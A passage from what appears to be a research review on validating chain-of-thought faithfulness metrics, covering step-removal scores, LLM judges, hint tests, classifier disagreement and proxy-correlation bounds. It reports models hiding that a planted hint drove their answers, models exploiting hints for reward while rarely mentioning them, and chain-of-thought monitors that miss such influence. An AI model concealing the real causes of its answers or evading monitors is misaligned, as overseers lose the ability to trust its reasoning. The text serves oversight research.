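The pooled AUROC compares each of the 412 faithful chains with each of the 221 unfaithful ones. In 47% of these pairs, the faithful chain has a correct answer and the unfaithful chain has a wrong one, so either correctness or faithfulness could explain a difference in their scores. The AUROC for these pairs alone is 0.300. Within each row of the table, the two chains in a pair are both right or both wrong, so correctness cannot explain the order of their scores.

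The inversion persists among correct answers. Among incorrect answers, neither the step-removal score nor any other metric in the audit has a detectable relationship with the labels. The intervals are wide, so the audit could have missed a moderately useful metric.

An LLM judge did better in both groups. Angdembay and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini the question, the options and the chain, but not the correct answer, and asked for an unfaithfulness score from 0 to 100. On all 1,303 labeled chains from the four models, its AUROC was 0.782, compared with 0.703 for incorrectness. It reached 0.830 on correct answers and 0.679 on incorrect ones. The 0.679 is slightly inflated because it pools models with different rates of unfaithfulness; within each model, the AUROC on incorrect answers was between 0.60 and 0.66. The drop from correct to incorrect answers was much smaller in algebra (0.905 to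 0.880) than in logic (0.799 to 0.624).

### How a good solution can get a low score

Faithful chains with correct answers had an average step-removal score of 0.230, while the averages for the other three groups were between 0.371 and 0.405. The group with the lowest average therefore contains the chains that most people would consider the best reasoning.

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that if a model really solved a problem, it can work out the answer again when a step is missing. A rationalization, by contrast, may support its answer only when all its steps are present.

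Suppose a ticket costs $20, groups of six get 25% off, and the question is what six people pay. Two invented models both answer $90. The first writes four steps:

1. Six tickets cost $120.
2. The discount is a quarter of the price.
3. A quarter of $120 is $30.
4. $120 minus $30 is $90.

The second model is bad at percentages and has landed on $90 more or less by luck. It writes:

1. Groups pay less than full price.
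2. The full price is over $100.
3. Groups often save about $30.
4. That brings the total to $90.

The probability of answering $90 might then change like this:

| Deleted step | Model that solved it | Model that rationalized |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.30 |

The changes average 0.03 for the first model (0.01, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.07) and 0.35 for the second (0.10, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.60). The step-removal score therefore rates the rationalization as more than ten times as faithful as the solution. KL-Nec has the same weakness, since it also falls when a model could have reached its answer without its chain.

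This explanation works only if the second model was weakly committed to $90, for example because it was a lucky guess, and then relied on the written steps to keep giving that answer. If the model had firmly decided on $90 before it wrote anything, it should still answer $90 when a step is missing. Lanham and colleagues based their test on this reasoning, which predicts low scores for post-hoc chains.

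But in that case the answer did depend on the steps, and the score correctly reflects that. The second chain's flaw is that its steps are a poor argument for $90. The annotators were looking for such poor connections, and they put 58% of the unfaithful chains in the spurious category. So the score may be a reasonable measure of dependence that researchers have compared with labels for something else. Angdembay and colleagues come close to this view when they call the score a measure of "answer–reasoning coupling".

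Researchers could test whether the ability to re-derive the answer causes the inversion by measuring how likely each model is to give its answer with no chain, then comparing faithful and unfaithful chains for which that probability is the same. If so, the inversion should mostly disappear. Chain length is a less promising explanation, because when Angdembay and colleagues adjusted for the number of steps, the reversed score's AUROC on correct answers fell only from 0.667 to 0.643.

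### How far the result depends on the labels

The annotators were told to judge the reasoning and not the answer. However, Angdembay and colleagues think it plausible that the annotators could see which answers were correct, and an expert could often work it out anyway. If a wrong answer made the annotators more suspicious of the chain, the 69% and the 0.696 are both too high. Suspicion of wrong answers wouldn't easily explain the inversion among correct answers, though.

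Angdembay and colleagues got almost the same split when they replaced the benchmark's four-way code for faithfulness and correctness with its separate yes-or-no label for unfaithfulness. This makes it less likely that errors in the four-way code explain the split, but the same people assigned both labels, so any limit on what they saw could affect both.

Until July 27, 2026, the benchmark's documentation swapped the codes for correct and incorrect answers, so anyone who followed it would have attributed the inversion to incorrect answers. Angdembay and colleagues checked the codes against the models' stored answers and found that 679 of the 682 chains coded "correct and faithful" had answers that matched the key. The codes also reproduced the accuracy figures in the benchmark's paper only when read this way. The swap did not affect the pooled AUROC of 0.349, which uses the yes-or-no label.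 If that label were also reversed, the LLM judge would have scored well below 0.5.

The labels also changed between versions. Shen and colleagues report 1,183 chains in their paper, including 185 unfaithful chains with correct answers. The later release has 1,303 chains but only 107 of that kind. By the paper's counts, 52% of unfaithful chains have wrong answers, compared with 69% in the release, and incorrectness alone would predict unfaithfulness with an AUROC of about 0.64. The old labels are no longer public, so nobody can check whether they also show the inversion among correct answers. That inversion is based on 74 unfaithful chains, so label changes on this scale could affect it.

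Angdembay and colleagues attempted a replication without annotators. They ran a hint test on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with algebra questions, but hinted at the correct answer, and only on questions the model had first got wrong. The unfaithful group contained chains that led to the correct answer without mentioning the hint, and the faithful group contained chains from questions the model got right the first time. All answers in both groups were correct, so correctness could not confound the comparison. The step-removal score was inverted again, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. A differently worded hint gave 0.390 and 0.270.

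The way the groups were formed confounds the comparison. The faithful chains come from questions the model had answered without help, and the unfaithful ones from questions it had failed. If the score is low whenever a model can answer without help, it will be lower for the first group however faithful the chains are. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the replication more as support for their explanation than as independent evidence about faithfulness. The labels are also noisy, because when asked again without a hint, Llama solved 59% of the questions it had supposedly failed. Internal signals that distinguished the hint cases carried over to the annotated chains only in some settings.

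The evidence for an inversion on this benchmark's correct answers is fairly good, but it is unclear how general the inversion is. The evidence comes from two small models, and in the pooled data the inversion was much stronger in one (0.29) than in the other (0.43).

### Would reversing the score repair it?

Reversing the score's sign gives an AUROC of 0.667 on correct answers and 0.530 on incorrect ones, so the reversed score would have some value for someone who already knew that an answer was right. Someone who didn't know would struggle to separate faithful chains with wrong answers, which average 0.371, from unfaithful chains with correct answers, which average 0.405. A cutoff low enough to catch most of these unfaithful chains would also flag many of the faithful ones.

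The reversed score also fails as a definition of faithfulness, and so would a reversed KL-Nec. If a model wrote only rows of dots before answering, deleting a row would probably change nothing, so the dots would count as perfectly faithful reasoning.

The right sign may also vary by task. One of the detectors that Shen and colleagues tested deletes steps and checks whether the final answer changes. For Llama, its kappa was 0.28 in algebra and −0.16 on TruthfulQA. The detector's output is only yes or no, so it is only loosely comparable to a step-removal score. But the pattern makes sense if the sign depends on how often a model can answer without its chain of thought. In that case, a sign learned on one set of questions could be wrong for another.

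Choosing the sign after seeing the data also inflates AUROC, because the reported value can't fall below 0.5. An uninformative score would average about 0.61 with ten faithful and ten unfaithful chains, but only about 0.53 with 289 and 74, so chance is a poor explanation for the 0.667. Angdembay and colleagues limited the problem by fixing each metric's intended direction in advance, then choosing the reversed sign once, on the full data, and keeping it for both groups.

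Large samples make a chance result unlikely, but they can't show that the reversed sign comes from the metric rather than from this particular mix of questions, models and annotators. To show that, researchers would have to predict the reversed direction in advance and test it on new questions and new models, analyzing correct and incorrect answers separately. If the prediction held, the reversed score would predict annotators' labels, but researchers would still need to explain why reasoning that matters less to the answer should count as more faithful.

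## What do labels from LLM judges measure?

Expert annotators are slow and expensive, so many researchers check their metrics against LLM judges instead. Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, which scores how faithfully an explanation accounts for a hallucination (a fluent statement that the prompt does not support). Five judges, two of them versions of Google's Gemini, rated 100 explanations from 0 to 10. The judges agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa (chance-corrected agreement among more than two raters) of 0.85, and their average ratings correlated with the metric at 0.92. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the metric captures how a panel of models rates faithfulness, which seems right. They also make the stronger claim that it is a valid instrument for measuring faithfulness.

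The judges saw the prompt, the output and the explanation, but nothing from inside the model. Their instructions were to award up to 4 points for citing the relevant parts of the prompt, up to 4 for "mechanistic plausibility" and up to 2 for being specific and free of contradictions. A judge can assess all of these without knowing what the model computed.

In one example, the model was told that Chad had just renamed its capital Canberra, then asked whether the capital was called Canberra. It answered no. The explanation was based on real-world geography, and the judges gave it 2.15 out of 10. Bhatia and colleagues treat the low rating as correct because the explanation did not account for the renaming. But the model's answer didn't either, and relying on real-world geography is the obvious way to arrive at "no", so the explanation may well have been right about the model. A small, informal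 group of human raters gave it 3.30, so they seem to have read it much as the judges did.

Bhatia and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.89 between their explanations and the model's own chain of thought, but the chain of thought may itself be unfaithful. The 0.92 is good evidence that the metric agrees with how explanations read, but we still don't know whether it agrees with the model's computation.

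### Three classifiers and one set of chains

Judges don't always agree even on how a chain reads. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young got three different rates of acknowledged hints from the same 10,276 cases by using three classifiers:

- A list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", gave 74.4%.
- A pipeline started with the same patterns and sent the cases they missed to three LLM judges for a majority vote. It gave 82.6%.
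- Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

The gap between the pipeline and Sonnet is 12.9 percentage points, but they disagree on 27% of the cases. The pipeline alone found an acknowledgment in 2,046 cases and Sonnet alone in 722, and these disagreements partly cancel in the totals. (The published pattern-matching rates for the separate types of hint average about 82%, which doesn't fit the overall 74.4%, so the comparisons below use only the pipeline and Sonnet.)

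The choice of classifier also changes which models look faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of twelve under the pipeline, at 98.9%, and seventh under Sonnet, at 68.3%, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. As a result, Qwen3.5-27B leads OLMo-3.1-32B by 27 points under the pipeline but trails it by 13 under Sonnet. The two classifiers disagree on the order of 15 of the 66 pairs of models. This matters for validations like the one by Jia and colleagues, who used four LLM judges to decide which of two models was more faithful. With a less clear-cut pair, whether a metric passed could depend on which LLMs judged the models.

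### Mention and dependence

The classifiers disagree mostly on chains that mention a hint without giving it as a reason. Young describes a chain in which the model notes that the professor suggested B and then writes, "After careful analysis of the chemical properties, I also arrive at B." The patterns check for a mention of the hint, so they count this chain as faithful. Sonnet checks whether the chain says the answer depended on the hint, and counts this one as unfaithful because it presents the chemistry as the reason and the professor's suggestion as a coincidence.

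Sonnet's label seems closer to what faithfulness requires. If the professor's suggestion did change the answer, "I also arrive at B" is misleading. But the mention is enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether someone suggested an answer. Some of these models may have switched to B for another reason, in which case the chain could be accurate. Sonnet's label can't show why a model switched, because it is based only on the text, and Young had no human labels to compare it with.

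For sycophancy hints, where someone suggests an answer, the verdicts were as follows.

| | Sonnet: faithful | Sonnet: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: faithful | 1,095 | 883 |
| Pipeline: unfaithful | 2 | 54 |

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The classifiers agree on 1,095 + 54 of the 2,034 cases, so p_o = 0.565. The pipeline answers "faithful" 97.2% of the time and Sonnet 53.9%. If their answers were unrelated, they would both say "faithful" in 0.972 × 0.539 = 52.4% of cases and both say "unfaithful" in 0.028 × 0.461 = 1.3%, so p_e = 0.537. Then

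κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06

The kappa of 0.06 is low because Sonnet applies a much stricter standard than the pipeline, not because the two classifiers answer almost at random. The table shows that Sonnet also labeled unfaithful 54 of the 56 chains that the pipeline did, plus another 883 that the pipeline had labeled faithful. Given how often each classifier labels a chain faithful, the highest kappa they could have reached is 0.064.

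The pattern is different for other hints. When the answer was hidden in metadata, only Sonnet found an acknowledgment in 297 cases, and only the pipeline did in 151. Sonnet often applied the looser standard for these hints. For example, it accepted a vague remark about the "expected format" as a reference to the metadata. Kappa was 0.36 for these hints and 0.42 for hints that exposed how answers would be graded. A single figure for judge agreement would hide these differences between hints, in both the level of agreement and the direction of disagreement.

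### Does a missing hint make a chain unfaithful?

Even if every judge agreed on which chains of thought acknowledge the hint, researchers would still disagree about what the labels show. Zaman and Srivastava call a chain that omits the hint incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a few sentences can't include everything in a large, distributed computation.

To support this, they ran two other tests on chains that had failed the hint test. Filler Tokens replaces the whole chain with three dots and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. FUR, short for "faithfulness through unlearning reasoning steps", trains the model to forget one step at a time and checks whether this changes the answer it gives without a chain. Many of the silent chains passed, but the results varied widely. For Llama-3.2-3B on easy science questions, with black squares marking the suggested answer, 58 of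 95 silent chains passed Filler Tokens. For gemma-3-4b on a set of yes-or-no questions, with the professor hint, none of 83 passed either test.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question and estimated the probability that at least one of k chains would acknowledge the hint. With the professor hint, this probability reached almost 0.9 for gemma-3-4b at k = 16, but it barely rose with the metadata and black-squares hints. They take the steep rise as a sign that the professor hint is involved in the model's reasoning every time but mentioned in only some chains. They argue that if acknowledgment were random, the probability should rise similarly with k for every hint.

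The arithmetic does not support this. If each chain acknowledges the hint with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k does is 1 − (1 − q)^k. In the paper's main results on the science questions, gemma-3-4b acknowledged the professor hint in 17% of cases and the metadata hint in 0.4%. Over sixteen independent chains, those rates become 95% and 7%, so random acknowledgment at different rates would also produce one steep curve and one nearly flat one. Besides, a person monitoring the model usually reads only one chain, which may not acknowledge the hint even if another of the sixteen does.

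The judge's labels are another source of error. Against 100 human labels, the judge had an accuracy of 80%, a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. These figures imply that people found an acknowledgment in 16 chains, and that the judge found 5 of those and wrongly reported 9 more. A judge that always answered "no acknowledgment" would have been 84% accurate. The chance of a false report also grows with repeated tries. If the judge wrongly reports an acknowledgment in 11% of chains that contain none, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one among sixteen such chains about 84% of the time. GPT-4o made only one false report on the same 100 chains, but missed 12 of the 16 acknowledgments. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether missed acknowledgments affected their results by repeating the Filler Tokens and FUR tests on chains that contained no words from the hint, and the results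 hardly changed.

The better evidence is that silent chains shifted the answer even when attached to questions without the hint, so some of them carry part of the hint's influence. A reader still might not be able to recognize that influence.

The case for the hint test is strongest when a chain of thought affects the answer but omits an important cause. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes a difficult medical diagnosis task that the model cannot do well without a chain of thought. The patient's sex strongly affects the diagnosis, but the chain almost never mentions it. Replacing such a chain with dots would probably change many answers, so Filler Tokens would tend to count it as faithful, and someone checking the model for bias would get no warning. Filler Tokens and FUR test whether the reasoning affects the answer, while the hint test checks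 whether the reasoning discloses a cause that researchers inserted.

Lack of space probably doesn't explain why a model's chain of thought leaves out a hint, such as an answer suggested by a professor. As Young reports, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found that chains of thought that didn't mention the hint were longer on average than those that did. It also found that when training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

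Zaman and Srivastava accept that the hint test is a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence, so much of the dispute is about whether to call an omission "unfaithful". The distinction matters for validating a metric because poor agreement with verbalization counts against a metric meant to warn people about undisclosed influences, but we learn little from it about a metric meant to measure whether the written steps helped to produce the answer.

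### Changing the text and watching the judge

Researchers can test a judge more directly by making some edits to a text that should change the verdict and others that should not. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures invariance, which is how often the verdict stays the same after a harmless edit, and sensitivity, which is how often it changes after an edit that alters the property being judged. Both measures are necessary, because a judge that always gives the same verdict has perfect invariance and no sensitivity.

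One study tested whether LLM judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits to the claims widened their scope, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made the claims stronger, for example by deleting "may". The harmless edits changed only the formatting, the register or the order of clauses. Three people labeled all 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited, and a pair counted only if most of them agreed that the edit had its intended effect. Two kinds of padding that were meant to be harmless failed this check, partly because phrases like "as is well known" add a claim of their own.

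The researchers asked seven judges for graded scores and set the cutoffs between verdicts themselves to compare the judges at similar levels of invariance. On average, invariance was 0.945 and sensitivity 0.319, meaning that verdicts rarely changed after harmless edits but also stayed the same after about two-thirds of the edits that mattered. Verdicts changed for 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier (such as "some" to "all") and only 21.0% of edits that removed a hedge. These figures may understate how often edits affected the judges' scores, because a score can shift without crossing a cutoff, and anyone who uses only the verdicts would miss those shifts too.

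Overclaiming differs from faithfulness, and judges may be better or worse at reading chains of thought. But the method would be easy to apply to verbalization. Researchers could delete the sentence that credits the professor from some chains, reword it in others, and see which verdicts change. The method would not apply to faithfulness in the same way, because it relied on annotators comparing each claim with its evidence, and they had both. With a chain of thought, they would have the text but not the computation it is supposed to reflect.

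Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, work around this by testing a property visible in the text. They use "faithfulness" to mean that each step follows from the earlier ones and that no essential step is missing. They started with 450 mathematics solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. A language model then rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed from the earlier ones. The judges assessed either that step, given the ones before it, or the whole solution.

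| Judge | Flagged the altered step | Flagged the original step | Located the altered step in the whole solution | Reported an error in an intact solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most altered steps, but it also rejected almost three in ten good ones. All three judges did much worse on whole solutions, reporting errors in 40% to 55% of the intact ones. These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably be better at checking mathematics.

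Mittal and Arike also deleted steps and asked the judges to rate completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% of the middle steps deleted, the average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3. The reference rating was 2.17, but it came from GPT-4.1, which had seen the missing steps. The altered steps give a fairly firm test of the judges, but the completeness ratings only compare them with a better-informed judge.

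A judge that scored perfectly on these tasks would be good at checking arguments, but it could still give full marks to a flawless derivation that a model wrote after settling on its answer.

### When people can't tell either

*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, takes its labels from the model's behavior, which brings them closer to the model's computation. It introduces nine tasks that require a reader to infer something about a model from its chain of thought. Human reviewers and LLM monitors with carefully tuned prompts often did no better than chance. No single method was best on every task, but a combination of all the methods beat the human reviewers on six of the seven tasks where they could be compared.

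Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues describe an earlier version of the tasks in more detail. One task is a variation on the professor hint. A model answers each question 50 times without the hint and 50 times with it, and the hint always names the correct answer. If the hint makes that answer at least 25 percentage points more common, the chains that reach it count as deferring to the professor. If the hint makes almost no difference, they count as independent. The reader sees one chain from the hinted runs and has to say which kind it is. Checking the answer doesn't help, because both kinds of chain reach the correct one.

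Each method's score is the share of deferring chains it recognized multiplied by the share of independent chains it recognized, so guessing gives 0.25. A GPT-5.2 monitor without examples scored 0.77 on familiar kinds of questions, equivalent to recognizing 88% of each group. On questions about everyday physical situations, it scored 0.46, or about 68% of each. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.67 on those questions, which suggests the activations held information about deference that the monitor had not found in the text.

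The labels can overcount deference. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time without the hint and 90% with it. Two-thirds of its correct answers under the hint would have been correct anyway, but they are all labeled as deference. Ivanova and colleagues adjust their scores for this, but they can't identify which individual chains are mislabeled. In a related task about users' stated preferences, a baseline that used only the model's uncertainty reached an AUROC of 0.83 on unfamiliar questions, so a method could do well by detecting hesitation instead of deference.

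The poor human results matter for validation because researchers usually check judges against people. If people are near chance on a question, agreement with them shows only that a judge reads chains as they do. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports a related problem, that the steps that most affect an answer could be identified from the text reasonably well when the response was wrong, but hardly at all when it was right.

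### What more judges add

A panel of judges reduces the errors that its members make separately. Suppose each judge's rating has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error of n judges is

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If each judge's score has error variance σ², averaging five judges with independent errors reduces the variance to 0.2σ². If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces it only to 0.6σ², about as much as 1.7 independent judges would, and adding more judges can't reduce it below 0.5σ². Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the judges share, such as giving two extra points to anything fluent.

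Mittal and Arike's judges shared some of their errors. If they had missed altered steps independently, all three would have caught 72% of those steps (0.827 × 0.947 × 0.920). All three actually caught 79.8%, which means that some steps were easier than others for all of them. The overlap in errors was modest, and Mittal and Arike estimate that combining the judges could raise detection above 98%. But accepting a flag from any judge would also combine their false alarms. At least 29.6% of the good steps would be flagged, or about 44% if the false alarms were independent.

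Agreement within a panel does not show how much error its members share. Judges that follow the same instructions and favor the same kind of prose will agree closely whether they are right or wrong, so Bhatia and colleagues' kappa of 0.85 is consistent with either. Surface features can account for much of the agreement. Chen and colleagues found that simple classifiers using only surface form reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public data sets, including 67.4% of the human votes in one of them. They also point out that there is no reason to expect a larger panel to be more sensitive to the property it is judging.

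Disagreement between judges can be more useful than agreement. The 883 chains that the pipeline accepted and Sonnet rejected showed that the two were measuring different things, which a majority vote would have hidden. A panel is a reasonable way to find ambiguous questions, and to reduce noise once researchers have decided exactly what they are asking. Judges from different companies may share fewer errors, but researchers can measure how many they share only on cases where the correct label doesn't come from a judge.

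## What does agreement with a proxy imply about the truth?

An LLM judge is a proxy criterion, so a metric's agreement with it matters only as evidence that the metric agrees with the truth. Even if the metric correlates positively with the judge, and the judge with faithfulness, the metric may not correlate positively with faithfulness. Langford, Schwertman and Owens (2001) give an example from baseball. Among New York Yankees with more than 300 at-bats, players who hit more triples tended to have more hits overall, and players with more hits tended to have more home runs. Yet triples and home runs were negatively correlated, presumably because triples take speed and home runs take strength.

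### How much of a correlation carries over

Suppose a metric M has a correlation of a with a proxy P, and the proxy has a correlation of b with the truth T. Rescale all three to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. M and T then each split into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder, U or V, that has no correlation with it:

M = aP + √(1 − a²) U

T = bP + √(1 − b²) V

Multiplying these two expressions and averaging over cases gives the metric's correlation with the truth:

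r = ab + c √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

Here c is the correlation between the two remainders. Knowing a and b tells us nothing about c, which can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so

ab − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)] ≤ r ≤ ab + √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

*When is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves that r can reach both ends of this range. If the two correlations are 0.6 and 0.7, ab is 0.42 and the square root is √(0.64 × 0.51) = 0.57, so the metric's correlation with the truth could be as low as −0.15. If they are 0.8 and 0.7, the two terms are 0.56 and 0.43, so the metric's correlation with the truth must be at least 0.13.

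| Metric and proxy (a) | Proxy and truth (b) | Lowest r | ab | Highest r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.82 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.15 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.80 |

For positive a and b, the lower limit is positive when ab is larger than the square root. Squaring both sides and canceling a²b² leaves a² + b² > 1. If a and b are equal, each must exceed 0.71 to guarantee a positive correlation and be at least 0.87 to guarantee a correlation of at least 0.5.

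The last row of the table uses the correlation of 0.92 that Bhatia and colleagues found between their metric and a panel of judges. This guarantees that the metric correlates positively with faithfulness if the judges' ratings correlate with faithfulness at more than 0.39, but nobody knows whether they do.

The post also shows that r equals ab on average if the three variables are "generic", meaning that all arrangements consistent with a and b are equally likely. So ab is a sensible guess if we know nothing else about the variables. But we know that LLM judges and the metrics researchers compare with them may both respond to how well a text reads. Suppose a judge's rating is an equal mix of faithfulness and fluency, and the two are unrelated. A metric that measured only fluency would correlate with the judge at 0.71, as would faithfulness itself. The product ab would suggest a correlation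 of 0.5 between the metric and faithfulness, but the true value is 0. If the metric also penalized faithfulness slightly (0.99 times fluency minus 0.14 times faithfulness), it would still correlate with the judge at 0.60, but its correlation with faithfulness would be −0.14, the lowest value the bound allows.

The bound also assumes that a and b are measured on the same cases. Often, one study compares a metric with a judge and another compares the judge with people. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) works out how strong two such correlations must be to guarantee a third of a given strength. The result applies across studies only if each correlation would be the same in both, but a judge that agrees with people about algebra may not agree with them about medicine.

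### When the judge makes different mistakes on different models

Many criteria are yes-or-no labels, which researchers use to compare rates. Suppose a judge labels whether each chain of thought acknowledges a hint. Its sensitivity (Se) is the share of real acknowledgments that it finds, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of the other chains that it correctly labels as having none. If the true rate of acknowledgment is p, the judge will report a rate of

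q = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for two models, the (1 − Sp) terms cancel when we subtract one reported rate from the other, which leaves

q₁ − q₂ = (Se + Sp − 1)(p₁ − p₂)

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 would shrink a true difference of 10 points between models to 7. The models stay in the same order as long as sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, which is true of any judge that is better than guessing.

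The order can change if the judge's error rates differ between the models. Suppose model A acknowledges the hint in 60% of its chains, but often in roundabout phrases, so that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90. Model B acknowledges the hint in 50% of its chains and does so plainly. It also often mentions professors for other reasons, so the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The reported rates are

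Model A: 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 46%

Model B: 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 57.5%

With equal numbers of chains from each model, the judge labels 83% of them correctly, but its labels put model B ahead by 11.5 points when model A is actually ahead by 10.

The comparison depends on the judge's net error on each model, which is the share of false positives minus the share of false negatives. This is 4% − 18% = −14 points for model A and 10% − 2.5% = +7.5 points for model B, and the gap between the models moved by exactly the difference, 21.5 points. Jia and colleagues compared two models whose verbalization rates were 35 points apart, so the models' order would reverse only if the judges' net errors differed by more than 35 points. In Young's data, changing the classifier moved the gap between two models by 40 points.

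Someone who knows the error rates can recover the truth by solving the first equation for p. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The correction gives (0.46 − 0.10)/0.60 = 60% for model A and (0.575 − 0.20)/0.75 = 50% for model B. But the error rates have to be specific to each model. Pooling the two models gives a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.84. Correcting with these pooled figures gives 46% for model A and 64% for model B, which widens model B's false lead from 11.5 points to 17.5.

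Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, looked for this problem in a real evaluation. Six models answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, under several prompts, some of which pressed the model to give an answer. An automatic scorer labeled whether each response made an unsupported factual claim, using fixed rules and an LLM judge for ambiguous cases. The aim was to measure how much the pressure increased such claims.

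On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.916 out of 1 against labels from another language model. But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompts. These rates are rough, because each is based on only 20 to 38 responses without an unsupported claim, and the differences among them were not statistically significant.

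The more direct check used 300 pairings of a model with a question. Two LLM raters labeled the responses to four follow-up prompts for every pairing, so the prompts were compared on the same cases. According to the automatic scorer, expressing confidence in a model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral request to reconsider. Both raters put the increase at 2.3 points, with a 95% interval of −3.2 to 7.8 for the main rater. The scorer therefore overstated the effect by 7.0 points (1.3 to 12.8). Two other comparisons kept their direction, and none reversed.

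Crayton also tried the Rogan–Gladen correction on one of these other comparisons, in which the follow-up prompt also insisted that the invented thing existed. The increase was 11.3 points with the scorer's labels and 7.0 with the main rater's. The corrected estimate was 3.2 points, but its interval was wide, from −14.6 to 19.7, because the error rates came from only 48 responses per prompt. Both raters were language models, so the study measures how much a comparison depends on the choice of labels but can't detect mistakes that the scorer and the raters share.

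### A better proxy and a worse outcome

Researchers also use metrics to decide whether a change, such as a new training method, is an improvement. Medical researchers do something similar when they can't wait for the outcome that matters, such as survival, and judge a treatment by a surrogate endpoint they can measure sooner. In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) showed that a treatment can make the outcome worse even when it improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate improves the outcome. They called this the surrogate paradox.

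Here is an invented example with 100 patients who have an irregular heart rhythm. The drug affects survival only by correcting the rhythm.

| Patients | Does the drug correct the rhythm? | Survival with irregular rhythm | Survival with corrected rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Yes | 80% | 70% |
| 40 | No | 30% | 80% |

Correcting every patient's rhythm would raise survival from 60% to 74%, so a regular rhythm is good for patients on average. But the drug corrects the rhythm in 60% of patients, who happen to be the ones correction harms, and survival falls from 60% to 54%. The surrogate would probably impress someone who looked only at the treated patients, since 70% of those with a corrected rhythm survive, compared with 30% of the others.

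The paradox can also arise when a treatment affects survival directly, bypassing the surrogate. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives the example of a long-term risk of lethal toxicity. If this risk grows in proportion to the benefit, patients may gain nothing however much the surrogate improves. Confounding can also cause the paradox, because healthier patients may have better surrogate values and live longer even if changing the surrogate would not help anyone. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) credits VanderWeele (2013) with showing that a treatment's effects on the surrogate and the outcome need not have the same direction, even when surrogate and outcome are positively associated.

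In a randomized trial, three conditions together exclude the paradox:

- Among treated patients, those with higher surrogate values do at least as well on average as those with lower ones.
- For every cutoff, at least as large a share of treated patients as of untreated patients have a surrogate value above it.
- At every value of the surrogate, treated patients do at least as well on average as untreated ones.

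This is because we can turn the treated patients' average outcome into the untreated patients' average in two steps, neither of which raises it if the conditions hold. The first step gives the treated patients the lower surrogate values of the untreated group, which can't raise their average if the first two conditions hold. The second replaces their outcomes at each surrogate value with those of untreated patients, which can't raise it if the last condition holds. The untreated average is therefore no higher than the treated one. The invented drug violates the last condition, because among patients with an irregular rhythm, 60% of the untreated survive but only 30% of the treated do.

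*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* also offers conditions that researchers can test with observed data, but the data must include the real outcome for some patients.

 This 2016 paper therefore helps when outcomes are slow or expensive to observe. With faithfulness, nobody can observe the outcome directly at all.

A faithfulness metric also differs from a medical proxy like heart rhythm, which can itself affect survival. The metric is only a sign of faithfulness, as a thermometer reading is a sign of fever, so it is easy to change the metric without changing faithfulness. Rewarding a model for crediting the professor would raise its verbalization rate whether or not its chains reflected its computation any better. Some chains might then credit the professor for answers the model reached without help, which would make them less faithful.

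### One experiment or many

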